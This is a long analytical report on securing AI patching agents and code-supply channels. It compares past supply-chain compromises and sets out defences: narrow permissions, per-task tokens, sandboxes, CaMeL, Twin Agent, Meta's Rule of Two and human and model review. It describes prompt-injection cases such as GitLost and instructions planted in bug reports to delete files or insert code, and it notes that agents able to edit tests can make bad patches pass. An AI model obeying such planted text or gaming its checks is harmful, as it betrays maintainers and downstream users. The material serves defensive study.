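GitHub withdrew tj-actions for everyone on 15 March, and a clean copy was available eight hours later, according to BeyondMachines. A code host can therefore change what thousands of pipelines receive without asking their owners. PyPI used a similar power to block the malicious LiteLLM packages. An attacker who took over a host or registry could alter almost any project it stores, including those that patching agents had just repaired.

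Such a takeover is hypothetical here, so its row in the table below gives a judgement about what the attacker could do. The ratings in the last two columns are also judgements.

| Target | Reach | Permission | Speed of spread | Chance of going unnoticed | Difficulty of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's antivirus engine, 2017 | On by default in three Windows versions | Almost full control of the machine | As soon as it scans a crafted file | High for a careful attacker | Low: automatic fix, mostly within 48 hours |
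| CrowdStrike's updates | About 8.5 million machines | Windows kernel | 78 minutes | Very low: machines crashed | High: many repairs by hand |
| cPGuard's updates | About 2,950 servers | Full control of the server | About 72 minutes | Medium: up to 12 hours | High: stolen secrets stayed useful |
| Trivy | Over 10,000 workflows | Read pipeline secrets | Next pipeline run | Medium: about three hours | High: attackers came back |
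| CodeRabbit's key | Over 80,000 installations | Change code and releases | Limited by GitHub's request quota | High: no trace on CodeRabbit's servers | Low for the key, high for altered code |
| SolarWinds' build system | About 18,000 downloads | Change the finished product | Months | Very high: almost nine months | High: US told users to disconnect |
| XZ Utils maintainer | Linux systems that took the new release | Change code and releases | Weeks | High: found through slow logins | Medium: older work needed checking |
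| tj-actions | Over 23,000 repositories | Read pipeline secrets | Next pipeline run | Medium: up to seven hours | Medium: owners had to replace leaked secrets |
| Code host or registry (hypothetical) | Every project it stores | Change almost anything | Next download | Unknown | High: every project would need checking |
| Patching agent that only proposes | Many projects | None over the main code | As fast as maintainers merge | Medium: a maintainer reads the change | Low before merging |
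| Patching agent that merges for many customers (hypothetical) | Every customer that allows it | Main code | Next release | High: looks like an ordinary repair | High: each customer must find and undo it |

No target ranks highest on every measure. CrowdStrike's updates reached a huge number of machines quickly, but the crashes were obvious. The SolarWinds attack was slower and far better hidden.

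Update channels, build systems and code hosts are more valuable targets for someone who wants to alter software than the patching agents with the widest reach today, because they get changes to users with fewer people in between. The CodeRabbit key came closer because it combined very wide reach with permission to replace releases. An agent that could merge code for thousands of customers would be about as valuable a target as a large build system if those customers also published merged code automatically.

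However, the five measures describe what an attacker would gain, but not how hard it is to get. The XZ attacker worked for about two years, whereas Amiet got CodeRabbit's key with a free trial. Przymus and colleagues generated deceptive bug reports for a fraction of a cent each. An attacker might reasonably choose an agent that ranks in the middle because it takes little time or money to attack. The table also leaves out the value of what an attacker could read. An agent that can't change anything may still hold a list of unpatched flaws.

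### Estimating how many codebases a bad change alters

A simple formula shows why approval matters so much:

Codebases altered = codebases reached × share that accept a change without independent approval × share touched before detection

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent works on 10,000 codebases and proposes the same bad change to 30% of them before anyone notices. If all the codebases accept its changes automatically, the bad change gets into 3,000 of them. If only 2% accept changes automatically, it gets into 60.

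The 30% figure depends on the agent's speed and on how long detection takes. It would be right for an agent that handled 100 codebases an hour and ran for 30 hours before someone stopped it. To cut the damage from 3,000 codebases to 60 through faster detection alone, someone would have to stop the agent after 36 minutes, which is faster than anyone stopped the cPGuard or CrowdStrike updates.

The figure of 60 also assumes that independent reviewers catch every bad change. They won't, so the calculation should add the changes they miss:

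| Share of bad changes that reviewers miss | Codebases altered, if 2% accept automatically |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| 5% | 207 |
| 44% | About 1,350 |

The last row uses the miss rate of the combined AI check in the experiment by Trad and colleagues. An AI reviewer with that miss rate would prevent little more than half the damage, even though it reviewed every change.

The middle term means something different for a stolen key, because the thief doesn't have to send pull requests. The share then depends on what the key can change directly.

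The formula treats all codebases alike, though 60 altered codebases could do more harm than 3,000 if the 60 include a library that many other programs use. It also ignores timing. The same specialists can repair 3,000 programs one after another if the failures are spread over a year, but there aren't enough specialists to handle them all in one afternoon. When programs fail together, a company's backup system may also fail along with its main one. Two changes that are harmless separately could also create a flaw in a program that includes both.

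### The monoculture argument

People worried about one tool repeating the same fault everywhere long before patching agents existed. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned about the dominance of Microsoft's operating systems. In their introduction, which Mandl (2003) quotes, they argued that most computers were vulnerable to the same worms at the same time because most ran the same system. They thought the only remedy was to avoid a "monoculture", a farming term for growing a single crop.

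The paper started a heated debate about whether software monocultures exist. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) compared them to single-crop fields, which need ever more energy and fertiliser to keep going. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings and other software, so a worm may fail on some of them. Patching agents that share a model likewise have different permissions and work on different code.

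Patching agents concentrate trust to some extent, because a few companies make the strongest models. According to a commentary from RUSI, a UK defence research institute, many organisations are likely to rely mostly on tools developed by frontier AI firms in the short term. The commentary also raises the question of how government and critical infrastructure can avoid depending on those firms while still using the best tools. Buying from a second company may help less than it appears to, because agents using different companies' models often failed on the same repairs in tests by Shen and colleagues.

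Using more suppliers also gives attackers more keys to steal. It makes attacking every organisation at once harder, but it makes spying easier for someone who needs access to any one of several organisations.

### Whether a central service is easier to defend

A specialist company can afford monitoring and staff that a volunteer project can't. The company can also fix a flaw for every customer at once, as CodeRabbit did. If each customer had run its own copy, some would probably never have heard of the flaw.

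Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 projects each run their own agent and each has a 5% chance of losing its key in a year. On average, 50 projects a year lose control of their agents. If one well-defended service holds a key for all of them and has a 1% chance of losing it, the average falls to 10. But each year there is then a 99% chance that no project is affected and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. An ordinary project may reasonably prefer the central service, while a government that depends on all 1,000 projects may not.

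The assumption that the central service is five times safer could also be wrong. Aqua Security and Checkmarx both specialize in security, yet attackers got back into both after the initial clean-up.

### The cost of slow patching

People who want agents to have more power can point to how quickly attackers exploit new flaws. The security company CrowdSec tracked 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attacks began within a day of publication for 36% of them and within a week for another 27% (*Exploitation in 2026*, 2026). Rapid7, another security company, found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (as reported in Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026).

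Repairs are often much slower. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports Verizon's finding that organisations had completely fixed only about a quarter of the known-exploited flaws they detected. Repair times were also rising.

AI seems to be making the attacks more frequent. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks caused outages and break-ins, but none of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC thought good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

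This evidence is recent. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, at the start of November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, had already found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

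The figures from CrowdSec and Rapid7 cover only flaws that attackers used. By July, attackers had exploited just 1% of the flaws that AI had discovered, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). That share may have grown since, but it suggests that most of the backlog can wait for careful review while maintainers deal with the urgent flaws.

Much of the delay also comes after someone has written the patch. The NCSC found that even state-linked attackers often exploited flaws for which patches were available but victims had not installed them in time. Writing patches faster doesn't solve this problem, though an agent inside a company could help by updating third-party components in the company's own programs. The evidence on slow patching therefore supports automatic installation more strongly than letting an agent merge its own code.

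While a flaw is secret, a maintainer can spend two days checking a patch without giving most attackers extra time. The risk is that someone else finds the flaw or infers it from public clues. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into a working attack, so projects need to patch and release faster. A public pull request can be one of these clues, so a slow review is more dangerous in the open than in private.

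Rushed patches can also do harm. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times the previous year's figure, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Experts told the newspaper that rushed patches had probably caused some of that month's outages. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also links system failures to patches for flaws that AI had found. AI found the flaws in these cases, so they are better evidence about rushed patching in general than about patches that AI wrote.

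### Two views from the same agency

Two senior NCSC officials have argued for different approaches to AI defenders. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks automation currently favours attackers. An attacker can automatically check whether a break-in worked. Defenders often have no such check and have to act on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon considers automated defence too immature to rely on and wants a human to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

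Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, is more optimistic. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes his plan for a national network of AI agents that could find and repair weaknesses without human intervention, within limits their owners set. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio welcomed the plan but warned that it could amplify existing weaknesses if the government didn't explain how it would manage identity, data quality and supply-chain security.

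Chismon and Haigh disagree less about whether to pursue automated defence than about how soon defenders can rely on it. Chismon supports research towards it and suggests beginning with low-risk tasks such as summarising threat reports. Haigh accepts that the network faces "significant delivery challenges". On 1 December, Haigh also wrote the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it advises exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours. Few organisations could patch that quickly if a person had to study every repair at length.

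The network's design spreads out some of the risk. The NCSC will supply a shared platform and threat intelligence, while security companies and open-source developers build the agents that work inside each organisation. The agents may have different faults, but an attacker who took over the platform might still influence all of them. The first phase, for which the government has allocated £60 million, will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. If an agent blocks the wrong connection, its owner can usually unblock it, whereas a bad code change may be released before anyone notices it.

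## Limiting what an agent can read, run and change

An organisation cannot be sure that attackers will never take over or deceive its patching agent, but it can limit in advance what they would gain. Narrow permissions reduce the harm from takeover, deception and error. Short-lived credentials help mainly against takeover, and separating the part of the agent that reads untrusted text from the part that takes actions helps mainly against deception.

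### Permission to propose changes

A patching agent can do its main job if it is allowed only to propose changes, not to merge them, edit build-pipeline files or publish releases. This limit would have greatly reduced the harm from LiteLLM's October compromise, where agents that only had to open pull requests used an organisation owner's token. It would also have prevented anyone who stole CodeRabbit's key from replacing customers' releases.

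On GitHub, permissions alone make it hard to limit an agent to opening pull requests. The write permission that let CodeRabbit open pull requests also covered releases. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running coding agents in build pipelines, needs the same permission, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*. The agent can instead hand its patch to a small separate program that only opens pull requests, but someone has to build and protect that program.

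Read access needs limits too. In the GitLost attack, a public bug report made an agent publish private data, which was possible because the agent could read the organisation's private repositories as well as its public ones. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats this as a flaw in GitHub's system, whereas Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to the agent's settings. Both are partly right. GitHub's safeguards failed to block the leak, but an agent that could read only the public repository would have had no private data to publish.

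An agent confined to one repository can't check how the organisation's other programs use the code it is repairing, and it can still write a harmful patch for that repository. The deceptive bug reports by Przymus and colleagues would have worked just as well on an agent with access to only one project.

A project can also restrict who may start the agent. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 reusable AI components for GitHub pipelines and found that only 21 explicitly checked who was calling them, so most projects have to add the check themselves. Judging by the GHAgentCI dataset, many do.

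### One standing key or a token for each task

Suppose a company runs a patching agent for 200 repositories, five for each of 40 customers. The agent works on ten repositories at a time and spends half an hour on each. Its tokens last an hour, as GitHub's do, but the other numbers are invented.

In the simplest design, the machines that run the agent also hold the app's private key. A thief who copies the key can create access tokens for all 200 repositories from anywhere until the company deletes the key. If the company takes 12 hours to do so, the thief has had 2,400 repository-hours of access.

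The alternative is to keep the app's private key in a separate service. When a task starts, the service issues a token that covers only that task's repository and the permissions the task needs. Anyone who steals the token can access only that repository, for at most an hour. With this design, the CodeRabbit server that ran Amiet's code would not have held the key.

A thief who controls the machines running the agent can reach more repositories, because new tokens keep arriving. If the agent works through the repositories in turn, the thief can reach ten at first and will have reached all 200 after about ten hours. But the tokens expire, so the thief never holds more than about 20 working tokens at once.

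| What the thief controls | Repositories within reach | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Key for the whole service | 200 | Until the company deletes the key |
| Key for one customer | 5 | Until the company deletes the key |
| One task's token | 1 | Up to an hour |
| Machines running the agent | 10 at first, 200 after about ten hours | Until the company removes the thief, plus up to an hour |
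| Service that issues tokens | 200 | Until the company removes the thief, plus up to an hour |

The issuing service is now the main point to defend, because whoever controls it can get tokens for every repository. The design is still an improvement because this service never has to read a bug report or run a customer's code, so an attacker has fewer ways in. If the key is in a signing vault, an attacker also has to stay connected to keep using it, which gives the company more chance to notice.

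If the service gives tokens to any machine that asks, an attacker may not need to break into it, because a hijacked machine could request tokens for repositories where it has no task. The service should therefore check each request against a task list that the agent's machines can't edit, and refuse permissions above a fixed limit. It could also raise an alarm when demand rises well above the usual 20 tokens an hour. GitHub acknowledges that its own system similarly depends on tokens being issued correctly, since dividing an agent's work into stages doesn't help if a token has the wrong permissions.

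Short-lived credentials don't help if an attacker takes over a system that is allowed to use them, as happened to LiteLLM's release pipeline in October.

If each customer had a separate app identity with its own key, one stolen key would expose only five repositories. The company would then have 40 keys to store and replace. If it kept them all in one vault under the same password, a thief who got into the vault would still get all 40.

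Per-task tokens also make the agent depend on one service, and if that service failed, repairs would stop in all 200 repositories. An hour is long enough to do lasting harm, as the fake cPGuard update showed.

### Rehearsing the replacement of every secret

Aqua Security, Checkmarx, Cline, LiteLLM and Qodo all failed at some point to cancel or replace an exposed credential.

A company can look for such gaps before an attack by rehearsing a full replacement of its credentials. It lists every credential, cancels them all on a planned day, confirms that the old ones no longer work, and only then issues new ones. If a job keeps running on an old credential, something was missing from the list. The rehearsal causes a planned interruption, and probably some unplanned ones the first time.

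A rehearsal might well have exposed the cached credentials at Checkmarx. It would have helped Qodo less, because Qodo apparently didn't think the key needed replacing. Replacing secrets also does nothing about code that a thief has already copied or changed.

### GitHub's sandbox without secrets

A sandbox protects little if the secrets are inside it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that programs in a GitHub pipeline normally share one environment, where a misled agent could read any password and send it anywhere. Agentic Workflows, which GitHub made generally available on 28 October according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, separates them as follows:

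1. The agent runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub. A firewall lets it contact only approved websites.
2. Separate programs hold the GitHub token and the key for the AI model. They pass on the agent's requests without showing it either secret.
3. When the agent wants to change something, the system stores the request until the agent has finished.
4. Fixed rules then check whether the workflow allows that kind of change, limit the number (for example, to three pull requests), and remove any secrets. A second AI agent looks for malicious code.
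5. A separate job with narrow write permission makes the changes that pass.

This design would probably have stopped the attack RyotaK found in Anthropic's GitHub tool, and the same separation would have protected LiteLLM's publishing credentials in March. Cline would also have needed to keep the agent's stored files separate from its release process.

Coding agents need compilers and other programs, and GitHub says many of them break in an ordinary container. It therefore offers a looser mode in which the agent can use the machine's own programs and write to its home and temporary folders. The agent might then be able to read a password left in one of those folders.

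Project settings can also undo the protection. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protection doesn't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs that a project adds. A firewall also doesn't stop data from leaving through an approved site. For example, the GitLost agent published private data in an ordinary GitHub comment.

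Designers can further restrict what the agent runs inside the sandbox. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests replacing general commands with narrower ones, such as a file-search tool that can't also run programs. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) screens the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a website. A language model checks whether each request is safe and necessary for the task, which adds 47 seconds and about a third of a US cent to an ordinary task. A harmful patch could still get through, because a patching agent is supposed to edit source code.

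### Keeping strangers' text away from the tools

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable protection with current language models, so they propose six designs that restrict what an agent can do.

In the design most relevant to patching agents, one model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a second model that has no tools. For a coding agent, the second model might convert untrusted documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. This conversion is likely to remove any planted instruction, but it also removes the explanations and examples that a programmer would want.

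*L3M* (2026) takes the restriction further by having bug reports read by a component with no permissions. This reader answers one question, such as whether a report describes a fault in a particular part of the program, and can return only "yes", "no" or "unclear". A hostile report can cause a wrong answer but can't pass an instruction through the reader. This would probably have been enough to protect Cline's bug-sorting agent, but not an agent that repairs bugs, because that agent needs to know what went wrong.

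GitHub has added a filter that limits what an agent can read according to who wrote it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes settings that range from showing the agent only merged code to letting it see comments from people new to the project. A maintainer can approve a stranger's bug report by adding a label. The filter would block a deceptive report until then, but such reports look like ordinary requests, so a busy maintainer might approve one. The filter also lets through anything written from a maintainer's account, which would have included the account that put the backdoor in XZ Utils.

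### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, combines two models with a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an assistant that has to find Bob's email address in some messages and write to him. The model with access to tools sees only the user's request and writes a short program to read the messages, extract the address and send the email. A second model, without tools, does the extraction. Ordinary software runs the program and labels the address with its source. Before the email goes out, a fixed policy uses the label to allow or block it.

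An instruction planted in the messages therefore can't add a step to the plan. It can still substitute a false address, but a suitable policy could block that address because it came from an untrusted source.

CaMeL is very effective against such attacks in tests, but it gets much less work done. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) gives averages for three models on AgentDojo and on a more open-ended test introduced in *AgentDyn* (2026).

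| Test | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without a defence | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Hu and colleagues | 61.9% | 30.9% | 41.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, *EvoSafeHarness* | 71.5% | 41.0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, *EvoSafeHarness* | 73.3% | 0% | 12.8% | 0% |

The last row is weak evidence of security, since an agent that completes no tasks is also hard to misuse. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports similar results on AgentDojo, where CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

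All these figures come from teams promoting a rival design and may be somewhat unfair to CaMeL. Hu and colleagues cut the number of times CaMeL could retry a plan from ten to three, though they put the original result at only about 35%. CaMeL also needs a description of each tool's output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls writing these descriptions a modest, one-time job, and a test without them would make CaMeL look worse than it is.

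CaMeL is poorly suited to patching agents for two further reasons. It treats the user's request as trusted, but when an agent starts work on a public bug report, the request comes from a stranger. If the designers treat the report as untrusted, the planning model has to write its program before it knows what the bug is, although repair usually means trying a fix, reading the error and trying again. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most can't support tasks that depend on what the agent reads along the way, such as SWE-bench bug repairs.

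The labels would not help much with the patch either. A policy could use them to identify patches based on a stranger's report, but those would include every patch the agent wrote from public reports, good or bad.

CaMeL's protection may also be weaker when an agent works through a command line, as most coding agents do. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and another permission system on such agents, using five models. In nine of ten comparisons, the attack rate was not clearly different from that without a defence. One possible reason is that a single command-line tool can do almost anything, so limiting which tools an agent may call restricts it very little. The finding covers only the paper's own adaptations.

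### Short hints for a bug-fixing agent

Hu and colleagues tested separation on bug repair, using 232 bugs from SWE-bench Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They planted instructions to delete a file or add a secret code in the bug reports. The undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs and obeyed the planted instruction 97% of the time. When the agent that wrote the patch received nothing from the bug report, no attack worked, but the agent fixed no bugs.

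In their own design, Twin Agent, one agent reads the report and sends hints of at most 100 characters to another, which edits the code but never sees the report. A detector blocks suspicious hints. This version fixed 62.5% of the bugs and resisted all the basic attacks, at about twice the running cost. When the researchers designed attacks specifically for it, 11 of 232 succeeded (4.7%). None of the 11 worked again when each was run five more times, so luck probably played a part, but an attacker can try many times.

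Of these designs, Twin Agent is the most promising for agents that patch code because it keeps the agent useful. However, the planted instructions had nothing to do with the bug, so they were easier to recognise than a false account of how the program should behave. A hundred-character hint is enough to tell the second agent that a safety check wrongly rejects valid files. The second agent also reads the repository directly, so misleading text in the code would reach it without passing through a hint.

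### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a simpler test. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It reads untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

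A patching agent that reads public bug reports, has access to unpublished flaws and can push code combines untrusted input, secret information and the power to make changes. Its designers could remove the first by giving it only reports from trusted people. Meta suggests a similar limit for an internal coding agent, which would see only data from approved authors. The designers could remove the second by running the agent on public code in a sandbox without secrets, or the third by requiring a person to approve every change.

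Removing private data works less well for patching agents than for most others, because a public repository may contain no secrets and still supply software to millions of machines. A harmful change to it can do great damage, even though Meta expects an attack to have no meaningful impact if the agent can't reach anything sensitive. It therefore makes sense to count permission to change a widely used project as access to a sensitive system. An agent that had this permission and read public reports would then break Meta's rule even if it held no private data.

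Such an agent would need a person's approval or another reliable check on its changes. Meta warns that people may confirm a request without reading it, and that agents are hard to run in the background if they constantly need approval. The rule also isn't meant to prevent an agent's own mistakes, so a patching agent can follow it and still write a bad patch.

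## Checking and releasing an agent's patches

An agent with narrow permissions can still write a bad patch. Human reviewers and automated checks may catch the patch before it is merged, and release controls can slow its spread if it gets through. The reviewers and checks work mainly against deception and error, because an attacker who steals permission to publish can often bypass them. Release controls also help against takeover.

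### Human approval and the volume of patches

The simplest check is a rule that a second person must approve every change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) cites Debian and OWASP guidelines that require human review of all pull requests. (OWASP is a non-profit that publishes software-security advice.) The software company StrongDM instead tells its coding agents that humans must not review their code.

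Approval helps against takeover only if the thief can't supply it. LiteLLM's October attacker, for example, satisfied a two-person rule with two stolen tokens.

How well approval guards against deception and error depends on how carefully reviewers read the patch. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%.

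The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before. This suggests that people have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring, but they reverse changes when they notice a problem, and a subtle security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

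Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in summer 2026. Of these, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% said this happened more often and 19% less often. One developer said of rushed authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Developers who used AI to review did not find it easier to keep up, although most thought it made their reviews better and faster. Only about 9% of those invited took part, so the sample may over-represent people with strong views.

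Of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents to fairly popular GitHub projects, 61% had no recorded review and only about 16% had a human reviewer, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026). But in projects that also had human-written pull requests, people reviewed about 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones, so a project's habits may matter more than who wrote the code. Some maintainers may also have read a patch and then merged or closed it without leaving a review.

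A project can reduce the load on its reviewers by limiting how many patches an agent may have open at once, though some flaws will then take longer to fix. Newman and colleagues also recommend that patch authors get an AI review before asking for a human one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), based on a survey of 239 practitioners, recommends showing reviewers in advance where AI was involved, what evidence supports the change and who is responsible for it.

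### What a careful reviewer can catch

Reviewing a complex patch is hard even with plenty of time. Mierczuk and colleagues at 1Password, quoted by Wheeler, argue that judging such a patch with confidence often takes at least as much understanding as writing a correct one. If so, the agent saves little work. 1Password put the average cost of generating and testing a patch at $2.11 with OpenAI's model and $2.81 with Anthropic's, but these figures exclude the cost of confirming that the patch is right.

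This argument is convincing for the complicated flaws 1Password studied, but many repairs change only a line or two. Rejecting a bad patch can also take much less work than proving a good one complete, because a single failing input is enough to reject it. When a patch needs that much study, a maintainer may do better to use only the report and write the repair themselves, as aiohttp's maintainers did.

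People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's data labels and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Correcting a patch usually takes far more effort than accepting it.

One remedy is for the maintainer to judge the patch before seeing the AI reviewer's comments. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on AI advice when they have to decide first. But 57% of the developers in one part of Newman's survey used AI comments to understand a change or choose where to look, so hiding the comments would probably slow them down. The comments may not help much with serious flaws anyway. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found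 more minor problems, but didn't find a larger number of serious ones or finish faster.

### Tests the agent cannot see or edit

Anthropic advised 1Password to check patches by running code instead of relying on inspection, and to have experts do the final review. This works only if the agent doesn't control the tests. An agent that can edit them can make a bad patch pass, and one that can read them may write a patch that handles only the tested cases. For example, many patches that stopped the known crash failed the hidden tests used by Le and colleagues.

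Agents can still help by writing tests. In Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits accompanies fixes with tests and tools that generate malformed input. But an agent that misunderstands a flaw will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding, so these tests are more useful for catching later mistakes than for checking the patch.

A project rarely has hidden tests ready for a flaw it has just learned about, but it can create them by fuzzing, which means running the program on many automatically altered inputs. Shen and colleagues began with the file that caused the crash. Their fuzzer followed the same path partway through the program, then tried other branches. In ten minutes, it typically found 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four for ordinary fuzzing. The top three agents' patches nearly always stopped the original crash, but they stopped all the new crashes only 76% to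 82% of the time.

Comparing the patched program's output to a correctly repaired copy's output caught further mistakes. Without this comparison, the agents' success rate would have looked 8.1 percentage points higher on average. The researchers read all 18 Codex patches that only this comparison had rejected, and every one was wrong.

Outside an experiment, a project does not yet have a correctly repaired copy of the program to check a patch against. It can compare the patched program with the unpatched one, but a correct repair may intentionally change the output, so someone has to decide which differences are intended. A short list of differences may be easier to judge than the patch itself.

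These tests are best at catching errors, and a deceptive patch can pass them if the attacker's flaw stays inactive during testing. They could still catch some attacks, such as the 13 patches in the experiment by Przymus and colleagues that reopened old vulnerabilities. A project that keeps the inputs that triggered its past flaws can test every new patch against those inputs. Comparing the behaviour of the old and new versions could also reveal that an agent has removed a safety check, if the test inputs include one that the old version rejected.

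### A second model as reviewer

Models can often recognise flaws in code they have written themselves. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested models on 89 pieces of their own code with mathematically proven vulnerabilities, and the models identified 70. The CodeQL scanner found none in a set of 90. All the code in the models' review was vulnerable, so the test didn't measure false alarms.

A model from another developer may notice different flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to make the same errors if they came from the same developer, but also if both were accurate. So another developer's model may add less protection as models improve.

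A second model can also make good code worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 review each other's solutions to programming problems. Claude fixed 26 of Codex's failures and broke 5 of its working solutions, while Codex fixed 3 of Claude's failures and broke 13 of its working solutions. The two pairings' final scores did not differ significantly, but Claude's solutions were significantly worse after Codex's review than without it. A project can avoid this problem by letting the second model reject a patch but not rewrite it.

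False alarms also take up reviewers' time. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examined 1,995 false alarms from models reviewing another model's work. About 9% seemed to come from the reviewing model's training, most often when it flagged a real tool or feature as nonexistent. The reviewing models rated 55% of their false alarms as major or critical, so a maintainer can't safely use those ratings to decide what to ignore.

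### Why two checks need different blind spots

If two checks each miss 10% of bad patches, the first lets through 100 out of 1,000. If the second check's errors are independent of the first's, it catches 90 of those, and 10 bad patches (1%) get past both. If the two checks miss exactly the same patches, the second catches none of the 100, and the miss rate stays at 10%.

Most pairs of checks fall in between. If *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.09*r*.

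| Correlation between misses | Bad patches that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the number of bad patches that get through. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) warns that a model reviewing code from its own family may add little, especially if it is given only the code. A written description of what the program should do gives the reviewer something separate to check the code against.

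The experiment by Przymus and colleagues allows a rough comparison with real checks. Their best filter examined the bug reports and caught 24 of 51 attacks, while Copilot reviewed the patches and made a security-related comment on 30. If the misses had been independent, the two checks would have caught about 40 attacks between them. If the filter had caught only attacks that Copilot also caught, the total would have been 30. The actual total was 37, including some attacks caught by other filters. The two checks may have overlapped relatively little because they examined different material.

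An AI reviewer may also catch bugs that people miss. *False positive identification rate*, a reader's comment by Paf (2026) on the Linux news site LWN, describes a test of the AI reviewer Sashiko on Linux patches that people had accepted and developers later had to fix. Sashiko caught about half of the bugs. A reader's comment is weak evidence, but the test measures the right thing, because a second check helps only if it catches what the first one missed.

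Checks that use the same information can make the same errors, as the graders in the FLAWED study did when they relied on a faulty official repair. Using more models also has limits. Team Atlanta got the best average results by choosing among patches from three agents, and adding more agents didn't reliably help.

Every extra check also rejects some good patches. If two independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of good patches, together they reject almost 10%, and someone has to review those by hand.

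### Controls on what users install

A signed record, often called provenance, shows which source code, build system and account produced a release. Users can set their machines to reject software without a valid record, which helps protect against takeover. In *Trivy compromised, Chainguard offers 12 free months and a supply chain lesson*, Robert recommends checking signatures and the identity of the build system as well as scanning for known flaws. A signature check could have exposed the forged Trivy changes, but not LiteLLM's October release, because the hijacked pipeline had signed it.

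Records that name the model that wrote each patch can also help clean up after an error. A vendor that discovers a repeated mistake could then find every project that might have it. But existing labels are unreliable. Duma and colleagues had to remove 1,044 pull requests from their human-written sample because bots or AI agents had created them.

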